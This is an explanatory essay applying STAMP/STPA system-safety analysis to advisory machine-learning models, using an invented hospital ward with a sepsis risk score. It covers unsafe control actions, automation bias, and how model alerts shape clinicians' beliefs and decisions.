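# Machine-learning decision support as an information source for human decision-makers: a system-theoretic safety analysis

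## Control loops, human beliefs and advisory models

Many machine-learning systems in safety-critical work are advisory models, which give their output to a person who makes the decision. For example, a hospital program scores patients for sepsis (organ failure caused by infection), and a doctor decides whether to treat them. Similarly, a cockpit display warns of nearby traffic, and the pilot decides whether to turn.

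An advisory model affects a patient or an aircraft only through a person's beliefs and the actions that follow from them, so its error rate alone cannot show how dangerous it is. For example, a doctor may ignore a wrong score or never open the screen that shows a correct one. Analysts therefore need a method that covers software and people in the same terms. One such method grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who treats accidents as failures of control.

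### Safety as a control problem

Older techniques treat an accident as a chain of failures. In an example from Leveson and Thomas (2018), moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and the fragments injure someone. To prevent the accident, engineers break the chain with stronger parts, backups or barriers.

That works less well when no component fails. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, and they gave false signals as the legs unfolded. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers could have expected the false signals, but nobody had written them into the software's requirements.

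Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), covers both cases. In STAMP, safety means keeping a system's behaviour within limits, called constraints, and an accident happens when the controls fail to do that. The causes still include broken parts, along with design flaws, confused operators and bad management.

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) applies the model to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor and warming it with ethylbenzene. Everyone, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had tested it again. Gas built up, and an automatic system trapped it by closing to keep liquid out of the flare. The operators, who had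 no reading of how fast the temperature was rising, thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat. The protection devices worked as their designers intended until the reactor burst. Leveson asks why adding heat looked right to the operators, whereas an investigator looking for failures would stop at operator error.

The evidence that this approach finds more hazards than older ones is weaker than its reputation suggests. In 2018 Leveson and Thomas wrote that STPA, the hazard analysis built on STAMP, had found every scenario the traditional methods found, and many more, in all the comparisons made. In 2026 Leveson wrote more cautiously that few scientific comparisons exist and that many published ones are weak. The comparison Leveson rates highest covers one fertilizer plant, and the account of it comes from Leveson, who invented STPA. An expert team there used HAZOP, an established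 method that looks for deviations from intended operation, and produced 436 actions but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a hydrogen fire.

STPA's standing with engineers is easier to establish. SAE published the first cross-industry STPA standard, J3307, on 26 March 2025. People from more than 47 companies contributed to it, according to *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025). Specialists from NASA and several aviation authorities have also tried the method on real systems in a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

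### One loop, part by part

STAMP describes a system as a set of feedback loops. In the automatic brake on an airliner, a teaching example from the handbook, the brake computer is the controller. It issues a control action, "brake", to a controlled process, the wheels of the rolling aircraft. Sensors return feedback, such as wheel speed and the weight on the wheels.

The controller has two parts. Its process model is its representation of the aircraft's current state, such as whether it is airborne or landed, rolling or stopped. Its control algorithm is the rule that turns this representation into a command, such as "if landed and still rolling, brake".

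A controller with a correct rule can still act dangerously if its model of the system it controls is wrong. During anti-skid braking, for example, the wheel-speed signal may drop to zero for a moment while the aircraft is still moving. If the computer records this as a stop, it follows its rule and does not brake, so the aircraft keeps rolling.

A human controller has the same parts. The process model is the person's mental model, and the control algorithm is their decision-making, which training, procedures and experience shape. In *Introduction to STPA*, Thomas (2020) writes "beliefs" next to the process model and describes them as formed from feedback "and other information". An advisory model can enter the loop as part of this other information. A doctor's beliefs about a patient draw on the examination, the laboratory results and the nurse's handover, and now also on a model's score.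 These beliefs can be wrong because information was false, late, missing or misread.

### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) turns the accident model into a procedure.

Analysts first decide what they want to prevent. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders cannot accept, such as a death or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard. The wind that carries it towards a town is part of the surroundings, which the plant's designers cannot control. "Brake failure" and "operator is distracted" are causes of hazards, so analysts do not list them as hazards. Leveson and Thomas also avoid the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard, because the description should specify what unsafe means. Analysts then invert each hazard to get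 a safety constraint. For example, "aircraft come too close" becomes "aircraft must keep the minimum separation".

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what.

In the third step the analysts take each control action and look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways this can happen, here with the automatic brake:

1. The controller does not give the action: no braking as the aircraft rolls after landing.
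2. The controller gives it where it does harm: braking during a normal takeoff.
3. The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order: braking starts too long after touchdown.
4. The action stops too soon or lasts too long: the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

The fourth way applies only to actions that have a duration. Giving the wrong amount, such as too little braking, falls under the second.

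The context in an unsafe control action has to be the true state of the world. "The computer brakes during takeoff" is a proper unsafe control action, but "The computer brakes when it wrongly registers a landing" includes a cause, which belongs to the next step. Under this rule, a human controller's decision can count as an unsafe control action even if any competent person with the same information would have made it. Analysts use the label to identify behaviour that the system should prevent, not to assign blame.

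In the fourth step, analysts work backwards from each unsafe action to loss scenarios that could explain it. A scenario might involve a false belief, a poor rule, broken equipment or a bad command from another controller. Analysts also look for safe commands that never take effect, as when a doctor orders a drug and the order never reaches the pharmacy.

### Reading a control structure

Leveson and Thomas allow five kinds of element in the diagram: controllers, control actions, feedback, controlled processes, and inputs and outputs that are neither control nor feedback. Each element has authority over the ones directly below it, so commands point down and feedback points up. Controllers on the same level may exchange information along horizontal arrows. The diagram shows what information can pass between people and machines, but not the cables and screens that carry it.

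An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists. Air traffic control sits above the flight crew and sends it instructions, but the arrow does not imply that the radio works, that the instructions are correct or that the pilots comply. Pilots may disobey an instruction when safety requires it, and their place in the diagram stays the same.

Hospital software needs all five kinds. The diagram in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025) shows treatment and tests running down from clinicians to the patient, and symptoms and reactions running up. The information system sends alerts to the clinicians, and the legend includes a separate arrow for anything that is neither control nor feedback. The right arrow for a particular model depends on its role in practice, not on its name or marketing.

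### Three kinds of advice

*The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines clinical decision support by what it gives the clinician: possible diagnoses, alerts, and treatment recommendations to approve. These categories fit advisory models in general if we broaden the first slightly.

An estimate, such as "30% risk of sepsis" or "another aircraft 300 feet below", describes the state of the patient or aircraft. The person still has to judge whether that is worrying and what to do about it. With an alert, somebody has already decided what level justifies an interruption, and often that was not the person at the bedside. A doctor who gets no alert may therefore conclude that the patient is fine. A recommended action, such as "start antibiotics" or "climb", also contains a judgement about what to do. These categories can overlap in practice.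 For example, a red score beside a ready-made antibiotic order is close to a recommendation, even if the hospital doesn't call it one.

People can give any of these too much weight or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems that the system did not flag. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction between over- and under-reliance to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.

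In STPA, both tendencies are causes of unsafe control actions, so they belong in the fourth step. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives an example from public benefits in which an official could overturn a tool's wrong recommendation but does not, perhaps because of automation bias, and a citizen loses eligibility. The unsafe control action is the official's failure to correct the recommendation, which is the first of the four ways a control action can be unsafe, and automation bias is one possible cause.

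### A ward with a sepsis score

The running example is an invented hospital ward. A model reads vital signs and laboratory results from the electronic record and gives every patient a sepsis risk score. When a score passes the hospital's threshold, the doctor on duty gets an alert. The doctor decides which tests to order and whether to start antibiotics, without a treatment recommendation from the model.

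Sepsis suits the purpose because delaying antibiotics and giving them unnecessarily can both do harm. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) put sepsis-related deaths at about 13 million a year in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline. According to epocrates' summary, the guideline recommends giving antibiotics for septic shock, the most dangerous form, immediately and ideally within an hour. But the University of Michigan's *Surviving sepsis* reports that studies there found that broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act against many kinds of bacteria, kill off the gut microbiome and lead to higher mortality. Kathryn Pendleton, who directs a medical intensive care unit, says in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation antibiotic stewardship* that the guideline has "backed off a bit" from the one-hour rule towards an approach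 based on risk.

The doctor is also rarely certain of the diagnosis. Prescott and colleagues grade it as definite, probable, possible or unlikely, where "possible" means that another illness is also a likely explanation.

Alerts may well help here. Prescott and colleagues cite a randomised trial with 60,055 patients in which hospitals introduced an electronic alert, staff education and feedback. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower (adjusted risk ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). Because the hospitals introduced all three measures together, the result does not show how much the alert contributed.

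Two earlier analyses supply a pattern for the ward's losses and hazards. Thomas's example of a pain-relief pump lists both overdose and under-dose as hazards. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, count staff burnout and reduced patient throughput as losses alongside injury and death. For the invented ward, the losses are:

- L-1: A patient dies or suffers serious harm.
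- L-2: The ward loses capacity to care for its patients, through wasted time or staff burnout.

The hazards, each with the losses it can lead to, are:

- H-1: A patient with sepsis goes without effective antibiotics for longer than the illness allows [L-1].
- H-2: A patient receives antibiotics without needing them [L-1].
- H-3: A patient with a different serious illness goes without treatment for it [L-1].
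- H-4: The ward spends staff time on tests and reviews that no patient needs [L-1, L-2].

None of these hazards is defined in terms of the model, whose false alarms and missed cases are possible causes of a hazard. The same list would apply to a ward without a model, so analysts can use it to compare the ward before and after the hospital installs one.

The basic loop looks like this:

| Part of the loop | On the ward |
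|---|---|
| Controller | The doctor on duty |
| Control actions | Order tests; start, change or stop antibiotics |
| Controlled process | The patient's condition and treatment |
| Feedback | Examination, vital signs, test results, the patient's own account |
| Process model | The doctor's beliefs about whether the patient has sepsis, how ill the patient is and what else could explain the signs |
| Control algorithm | How the doctor weighs the danger of waiting against the harm of needless treatment |
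| Other input | The model's score and alert |

The table leaves out the nurses who take the measurements, the pharmacy that supplies the drugs and the managers who set the alert threshold. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with an abstract loop like this and adding details like these when the analysis requires them.

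## Deciding whether the model informs the human or controls the decision

The table of the ward's control loop lists the sepsis score under "other input". Analysts could instead put the model on the feedback path between patient and doctor, or above the doctor as a controller. Its position determines which questions they later ask about it.

There are few published precedents for analyzing a model that informs a human decision-maker. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Most dealt with vehicles, ships and robots, where software acts on the world directly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists a human controller assisted by AI as a separate type of control system but leaves it out of the analysis.

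### One missed case in three drawings

Suppose a patient on the ward takes steroids, which can suppress fever, and develops sepsis with a normal temperature. The score stays below the threshold, so no alert goes out, and the doctor starts antibiotics many hours late. The doctor's unsafe control action is the same in every drawing: "The doctor starts antibiotics too late when a patient has sepsis [H-1]."

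Analysts who think of the model as a kind of sensor put it on the feedback path. In their diagram, the doctor is at the top and the patient is at the bottom. Orders for tests and antibiotics go down from the doctor to the patient. Vital signs and laboratory results go up from the patient to the model, which sends the score and alert up to the doctor.

Only controllers issue control actions, so a model in this position issues none and does not appear in the list of unsafe control actions. Analysts have to find its errors in the fourth step, as causes of the doctor's errors. They start from the late antibiotics, ask what the doctor believed, and arrive at "this patient does not have sepsis". Then they ask what feedback could have produced that belief. Two of the causes Leveson and Thomas list fit here: a sensor may respond badly to a correct input, or its designers may never have built it to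 detect the condition. They also warn that a controller may assume a default value when no feedback arrives, as when a doctor takes the absence of an alert to mean "low risk".

Drawing the model as feedback helps analysts trace bad data, because they can follow the arrow from the alert back to the measurement. However, it makes the model look like a sensor that reports a direct measurement, when the score is inferred from many measurements and managers chose the level at which it becomes an alert. If all the feedback runs through the model, the drawing also omits what the doctor can see at the bedside.

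In the side-input drawing, the doctor gets direct feedback from the patient, and the score arrives along a separate horizontal arrow. Analysts have to explain why the doctor's belief stayed wrong despite the direct feedback. Perhaps the doctor didn't visit because there was no alert, or noticed the patient's fast breathing and attributed it to pain. The two arrows look like independent sources, but the model and the doctor may both rely on the same vital signs. If a nurse last took them six hours ago, the score and the doctor's belief are both out of date. Analysts can show this shared source by adding arrows from the patient's record to the model and the doctor.

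In the controller drawing, the model is above the doctor and the alert is a control action. Analysts therefore ask the four standard questions about the alert, such as when its absence would lead to a hazard. They also ask what feedback the model gets about the doctor's findings and who is responsible for the model's threshold. But this drawing can make the doctor seem to be waiting for instructions, when a doctor can examine a patient and start treatment without any alert. An analyst who stops at the missing alert will not ask why the doctor didn't do so.

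For the missed case, the three analyses might contain these entries:

| Drawing | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenario | A requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback path | Doctor starts antibiotics too late | No alert arrives, and the doctor takes this to mean low risk | Doctors know which forms of sepsis the model tends to miss |
| Side input | Doctor starts antibiotics too late | No alert arrives, and the bedside evidence does not change the doctor's mind | Doctors examine patients on a schedule that does not depend on alerts |
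| Controller | Doctor starts antibiotics too late; model issues no alert when a patient has sepsis | The model depends heavily on fever, and nobody reports missed cases to its developers | Developers test the model on patients without fever |

Leveson and Thomas treat a wrong choice as a minor problem, because analysts who label a control action as feedback will skip it in the third step but should find the same scenarios in the fourth. This is true of the missed case, where analysts can identify the absent alert from any of the three drawings.

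It holds less well when people act against their own beliefs. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, nurse Adam Hart describes an elderly woman who arrived at a Nevada emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to follow protocol and give intravenous fluids. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter, judged that the patient's failing kidneys could not handle the fluid, and refused. A physician overheard the argument and instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment, so the details come from Hart.

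If Hart had obeyed and given the fluids, analysts using the feedback drawing would look for a false belief that led to the decision. But Hart believed, with good reason, that the fluids were dangerous, so the cause would have been the order. STPA has a category for this, an unsafe control input from another controller, but analysts are more likely to use it if their diagram shows the order.

### Estimates, recommendations and the two parts of a controller

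Advice can enter a human controller's process model or control algorithm. An estimate such as "30% risk of sepsis" enters the process model, and the doctor still has to weigh the danger of waiting against the harm of needless treatment. A recommendation such as "start antibiotics" is the kind of answer this weighing produces. A doctor may infer from it that the system detected signs of infection, in which case the recommendation also changes the doctor's beliefs. But a busy doctor can instead adopt the rule "order what the system recommends". The recommendation then enters the control algorithm directly, and the doctor's beliefs about the patient do not affect the decision.

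Whether the model gives an estimate or a recommendation affects what causes analysts look for and which remedies might work. When a doctor gives needless antibiotics after a wrong estimate, analysts look for a false belief, and displaying the evidence more clearly may prevent another. After a wrong recommendation, they also have to ask whether the doctor formed any belief about the patient. If the doctor was following a rule that doesn't use the evidence, showing more of it won't help.

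*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment that fits this account. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call for medical help or the police in response to mental health crises. Without AI advice, participants' decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the advice was a descriptive flag instead, participants kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

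The result shows that wording matters a good deal, even for clinicians. But a participant's choice between two services doesn't reveal what they believed about the person in crisis, so we can't conclude that recommendations bypass beliefs. Flags may also have a drawback, since people who disregard a wrong flag might disregard a correct one too.

An estimate also reflects judgements about what matters. The philosophical paper *Owning Decisions* distinguishes systems that recommend actions from "descriptive" ones that only supply evidence, but adds that descriptive systems can also favour certain goals and values. The ward's alert threshold, for example, reflects how many false alarms the managers will accept to avoid a missed case.

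### The neonatal sepsis model

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) drew a real sepsis model both as an adviser and as a controller. The model, a linear regression from a hospital in the Netherlands, estimates the risk of late-onset sepsis, which occurs after the first week of life, in very premature babies. It was one of three systems on which they tried PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline they were developing that adapts STPA to machine learning.

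Doctors struggle to recognise this illness because its signs resemble those of other conditions in newborns. Laboratory tests such as blood cultures often confirm it only at an advanced stage. Doctors therefore tend to give antibiotics on suspicion, and these drugs have side effects. The developers want the model to prompt testing before a clinician suspects anything. At the time of the analysis, it ran in shadow mode, producing predictions that clinicians did not use for diagnosis. Rismani and colleagues worked from published articles and conversations with two experts who had helped build the model.

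They name four losses: death or injury of a baby, lost time, damage to the reputation of the physician in charge, and loss of patient privacy. Their supplement adds a fifth, loss of quality, which covers both the care and the technology. They then draw three system boundaries, each enclosing the parts of a system that its designers and users can control. These boundaries cover the model from its training data to its use at the bedside.

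| Boundary | Main controllers | One of the hazards | Unsafe control actions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and processing | Data collection team, database manager, data processing team | The training data include features that exist because a physician already suspected sepsis | 9 |
| Model development and evaluation | Data scientist or development team, working with physicians | The model does not meet its performance requirements | 12 |
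| Clinical use | Physician and, if its use is compulsory, the warning system | The physician diagnoses sepsis too late | 12 |

Doctors order certain tests because they suspect sepsis, so a model trained on those tests may learn to detect the doctor's suspicion. It would then warn doctors after they have noticed the problem, which would defeat its purpose. An analysis limited to the ward would probably miss this data hazard.

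The list of clinical hazards is less rigorous because it includes "the physician misunderstands the output". Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, this is a possible cause of a hazard and belongs in the fourth step.

Rismani and colleagues drew two diagrams of clinical use, leaving out nurses and parents for simplicity. In one, physicians can choose whether to use the warning system. The physician is at the top, receives alarms as feedback, and has two control actions, which are ordering a blood culture, and diagnosing and prescribing. In the other, the hospital requires physicians to use the system. The warning system is above the physician, and its alarm is a third control action.

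The twelve unsafe control actions cover all three, so they follow the diagram for compulsory use. The alarm can be false, late, too frequent, or absent when the risk is high. Several of the loss scenarios would apply equally to the invented ward. For example, a physician might assume a baby is at low risk because no alarm has sounded, or clinicians might start to ignore or disable the alarms because so many are false.

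From this case and two others, an insulin pump and a set of image generators, Rismani and colleagues conclude that the parts of an AI system have no fixed roles. The same model informs physicians in a hospital that lets them decide whether to use it, but acts as a controller in one that requires its use, "despite its nominal role as a decision-support tool". They count something as a control action only if it limits what the recipient may do, so information that colleagues exchange does not qualify. A hospital can therefore change the hazards by changing a policy, without changing the software.

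This conclusion is about how to model the system. Because the machine-learning model ran in shadow mode, Rismani and colleagues based the clinical part of the analysis on simulated use and could not observe how a mandate would change physicians' behaviour.

### Control without obedience

Leveson and Thomas's account of control supports part of this argument. In their account, control does not imply obedience, so a compulsory alarm can still be a control action in a hospital where physicians often override it.

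Leveson and Thomas distinguish triggering a response from exercising control. A high-temperature signal may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the signal is still feedback. When pilots declare an emergency, air traffic controllers have to respond, but the pilots have no authority over them. An alarm is therefore not a controller just because someone must respond to it. Leveson and Thomas also expect a controller to make decisions in pursuit of a goal, and typically to supervise the level below and have authority over it.

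A simple sepsis alarm does not supervise the doctor, because nothing further happens if the doctor ignores it. A system that repeats the alarm and then notifies a senior doctor comes closer to supervising, but its authority comes from the hospital. Leveson and Thomas count standard procedures and priorities set by managers as forms of control. If a hospital's rule is "take blood cultures after every sepsis alert", the managers who wrote it are giving the command, and the model's alerts determine which patients it applies to.

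The best diagram for a compulsory alarm therefore puts the managers at the top, the model below them and the doctor below the model. Rismani and colleagues are right that a mandate turns the alarm into a constraint, but their diagram for compulsory use omits the managers, who could lift the mandate or change the threshold. The Nevada case had a similar chain of command. The charge nurse, not the flag, ordered fluids, following a protocol, and Hart's refusal did not change who had authority over whom. Pilots must likewise follow some collision advisories, and Leveson and Thomas accept that the warning system controls the pilots "in some respects".

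### When advice has become control

Hospitals tend to describe their models as support, regardless of how staff use them. A spokesperson for Hart's hospital told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of care teams. Analysts therefore need to look at how staff work with the model. A rule that obliges people to act on the advice is enough to justify drawing the model as a controller. Defaults, the burden of overriding, time pressure and override rates are weaker evidence that analysts have to weigh together. If the answer remains unclear, they can put the alert through the four questions anyway, since this adds only a few entries to the list.

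Rismani and colleagues write in one place of physicians who must use the warning system and in another of users who must follow its outputs, which are different duties. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. That policy controls how nurses spend their time but does not dictate treatment, which is consistent with Kaiser's reply that decisions remain with the care teams. On the invented ward, such a policy would contribute to H-4, the hazard of wasted staff time.

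Analysts can examine the defaults by asking what happens if the doctor does nothing. On the invented ward, an alert doesn't lead to treatment until the doctor places an order. Suppose the hospital adds an order form to the alert, with antibiotics already ticked. The doctor can now approve them with one signature but needs extra steps to decline. If the hospital then lets the order go through unless someone cancels it within ten minutes, the model is making the decision and the doctor has only a veto.

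A product's legal category does not determine whether it informs the clinician or controls the decision. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision support software the agency regulates as a medical device. According to CITI Program, a training organisation, unregulated software may inform or influence clinicians "without replacing or directing" their judgement, and order sets that follow clinical guidelines typically qualify. But an order set that follows a guideline can still have antibiotics selected by default.

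Extra work, the need for permission and the risk of blame can all make it harder for a person to override a model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal story, describes how Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis, drew a patient's blood after a sepsis alert. The test was negative for sepsis. Beebe said she would have needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could have been disciplined if she had been wrong. UC Davis replied that the protocol was recommended, not required, and that nurses do not face discipline for an override unless it blatantly violates standards of care.

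Both accounts may be accurate. Beebe's beliefs about the rules are part of Beebe's process model, and they affect what happens to the patient even if the written policy is more lenient. Analysts therefore need to interview staff as well as read the protocol. They can also compare what happens to staff who follow wrong advice with what happens to staff who reject good advice. If only those who reject advice have to explain themselves, staff have a reason to comply that has nothing to do with the patient.

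Time pressure can lead people to treat a model's estimate as an instruction. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the FDA's earlier guidance held that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user cannot adequately consider other information. The 2026 version instead addresses time-critical use under the test of whether clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

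Analysts can judge whether the model informs the doctor or controls the decision on a particular ward by comparing the time the doctor needs to check an alert with the time the protocol allows. Suppose a doctor needs fifteen minutes to reach the patient, examine them and read the latest results. If the protocol expects an antibiotic order within ten minutes of the alert, the doctor can only accept or refuse without checking. If it allows an hour, the doctor has time to check before deciding.

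Override rates are easy to collect, but analysts cannot interpret them without knowing how often the alerts are wrong. Suppose doctors on the ward give antibiotics after 190 of 200 alerts, so they override 5%. If ten of the alerts were false, the doctors may have rejected exactly those ten. If a hundred were false, which is about the share Mitchell estimates for the monitoring alerts, the doctors gave antibiotics after at least ninety false alerts.

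A model can have authority over doctors even if they override it often, since people can disobey commands. A high override rate may mean that doctors go to the trouble of refusing many times a day. Comparing override rates over time is more informative. If the hospital starts requiring doctors to respond to the model's output and the override rate falls, while the model and the mix of patients stay the same, the new rule probably determines decisions that doctors used to make.

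## Tracing how advice leads to an unsafe decision

A wrong score on the invented ward harms someone only if the doctor acts, or fails to act, because of it. Analysts therefore start with the doctor's actions and work backwards to the model. This example uses the side-input drawing, in which the doctor examines the patient directly and a separate arrow carries the score to the doctor.

### Starting from the patient's true condition

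When analysts put the four standard questions to the doctor's control actions, they get a list of unsafe control actions (UCAs) like this:

- UCA-1: The doctor does not order antibiotics when the patient has sepsis [H-1].
- UCA-2: The doctor orders antibiotics when the patient has no infection [H-2].
- UCA-3: The doctor orders antibiotics too late when the patient has sepsis [H-1].
- UCA-4: The doctor stops antibiotics too soon, while the patient still has sepsis [H-1].
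- UCA-5: The doctor does not order tests for another serious illness when the patient has one [H-3].
- UCA-6: The doctor orders tests when the patient does not need them [H-4].

The context in every entry is a fact about the patient. No entry includes the score or what the doctor thought, because Leveson and Thomas leave causes such as beliefs for the next step. If UCA-1 read "when the doctor wrongly believes the patient is well", it would already include one cause, and analysts might overlook others, such as a doctor who recognised the sepsis but assumed that a colleague had ordered the drugs.

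Writing the score into the context causes a different problem. Analysts turn each unsafe control action into a constraint by inverting it. "The doctor does not order antibiotics after an alert" would become "the doctor must order antibiotics after an alert", which requires the doctor to order them even after a false alarm. The list of unsafe control actions would also omit the patient on steroids, for whom no alert goes out. Both errors occur because the analysts would be treating the model's output as correct while studying how it can mislead.

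Analysts also need the true state to finish a scenario. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft has landed but the brake computer gets no touchdown signal. Analysts have to explain how the signal could be missing when the aircraft really is on the runway. Perhaps the wheels are sliding on water and turning too slowly, or a filter is delaying the wheel-speed signal. On the ward, they have to explain how a patient who really has sepsis could produce no alert.

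The analysts suppose that a patient has sepsis and ask what could keep the doctor from treating it, so nobody on the ward has to know the patient's true state. They keep the entry for this unsafe decision even if the ward has a safeguard, such as a senior doctor's morning round, because STPA is a worst-case analysis. The senior doctor might come late or rely on the same score.

### Four ways a belief goes wrong

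Leveson and Thomas give four causes of a flawed process model, all of which can occur with a sepsis alert: the controller receives wrong information, misreads or ignores correct information, does not get information when it needs it, or needs information that does not exist.

**Wrong information.** A nurse may enter another patient's temperature, or the model may give a low score to a patient whose sepsis has unusual signs. It is harder to say when a probability is wrong. If the model gives a hundred patients a 5% risk and five of them turn out to have sepsis, the estimate was right for the group, but it suggested that those five were unlikely to have sepsis. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem with sensor readings that are correct but misleading, such as zero wheel speed on a moving aircraft. Analysts therefore need to look for harm from accurate scores as well as faulty ones.

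Correct information can still lead to an unsafe decision if the person misreads or ignores it. A doctor may read "30% risk" as "probably not sepsis" and move on, although a 30% chance of a deadly illness usually calls for action. The doctor may also connect an alert with the wrong patient, or be too busy to open it. A doctor who has never considered sepsis in a patient with a broken hip has no existing belief about it for the alert to change, and may read the alert without seeing its connection with the case.

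**Late information.** A score describes the patient at the time the measurements were taken. If the laboratory takes two hours to return a result and the program recalculates the score once an hour, the doctor may see a score based on the patient's condition three hours earlier. Results can also arrive out of order. If the laboratory releases a normal morning result after an abnormal evening one, a program that uses the latest result to arrive will lower the score while the patient gets worse.

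**Information that does not exist.** The ward's screen doesn't list the measurements that were missing when the model calculated the score, so the doctor cannot tell when a low score is based on very little data. No one later tells the doctor which patients without alerts turned out to have sepsis, so the doctor cannot learn how often the model misses a case.

### When silence looks like an all-clear

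The doctor can form a belief even when no alert arrives, but can't tell why none came. The model may have had good data and produced a low score. Or the nurse may not have taken the measurements yet, the link to the patient record may have failed, the alert may have gone to a colleague who has finished their shift, or the hospital may have excluded this type of patient from the system.

If the system is working, the absence of an alert justifies some reassurance. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that the model gives alerts for 40 of them and for 150 of the other 950. Of the 810 patients without an alert, 10 have sepsis, so the absence of an alert lowers the chance of sepsis from 5% to about 1.2%. If the link has failed, the chance stays at 5% despite the absence of an alert.

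A patient who looks ill starts with a higher risk. Suppose the doctor notices signs that the model does not use and puts the chance of sepsis at 40%. The model stays silent for 20% of patients with sepsis and about 84% of those without it. If those rates also hold for patients who look this ill, Bayes' rule gives

(0.40 × 0.20) / (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.84) ≈ 0.14.

The patient still has a 14% chance of sepsis. A doctor who has learned that patients without alerts are nearly always fine would judge this patient by the 1.2% figure, which is about eleven times too low.

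Software can also fill in missing data with a reassuring assumption. TCAS, the system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, assumes at startup that its own aircraft is on the ground. Leveson and Thomas point out that pilots can restart it in the air, where its starting values may be wrong. A sepsis model that substitutes a normal value for a missing blood test has the same weakness. It may give a patient a low score because nobody has done the test, and that score may lead the doctor to decide that the test is unnecessary.

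### From belief to action

These four causes apply to both computers and people, so they do not explain why a competent doctor would overlook an alert or act badly on a correct belief. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have extended STPA to cover such errors.

Thornberry's 2014 thesis, *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, added two categories of cause based on psychology. One is flawed detection and interpretation of feedback. On the ward, a doctor may miss an alert hidden behind another window, or see it and misunderstand what its colour means. The other is "inappropriate affordance of action". An affordance is something an object or situation lets a person do. An order form with antibiotics already ticked makes it easy to prescribe them, whatever the doctor believes about the patient.

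With these additions, Thornberry had five categories of cause for human controllers. Thornberry applied them to the In-Trail Procedure, a proposed manoeuvre for aircraft, and found causes and unsafe control actions that an earlier STPA analysis had not listed. This is modest evidence for the categories, since the same person designed and tested them.

According to France's *Engineering for humans* (2017), there was still no widely accepted, easy-to-use way to examine human behaviour with STPA. France and Thomas developed an extension that divides a human controller into three stages: updating beliefs, holding them, and choosing an action. Their conference paper of the same title (France and Thomas, 2017) sorts the beliefs into three kinds. The table applies their scheme to the doctor.

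| Part of the extension | What it covers | A problem on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about process state | The current condition or mode of the controlled process | The doctor thinks the patient has a viral illness, but it is sepsis |
| Belief about process behaviour | How the process will develop and respond to actions | The doctor expects sepsis to progress slowly enough to wait until morning |
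| Belief about the environment | Matters outside the person's control, including what other people do | The doctor thinks a nurse is checking the patient every hour |
| Updating | How the person notices and interprets a change | The doctor is admitting another patient and does not notice the alert |
| Choosing an action | Goals, competing tasks, habits and rules | The doctor suspects sepsis but treats a patient in cardiac arrest first |

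Analysts work through the three stages in reverse. They start with the unsafe action and ask why the person chose it, then what the person believed, and finally how those beliefs formed or failed to change.

Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016) worked through an early version of this procedure for General Motors in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*. In one of their unsafe control actions, the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and the computer fails to react to an obstacle. They listed the driver's relevant beliefs about whether the parking system is on, whether it is reacting properly, and whether an obstacle is in the way. They then looked for ways each belief could be false. For example, the system may have switched itself off without the driver noticing, or the driver may have noticed a change but not understood it.

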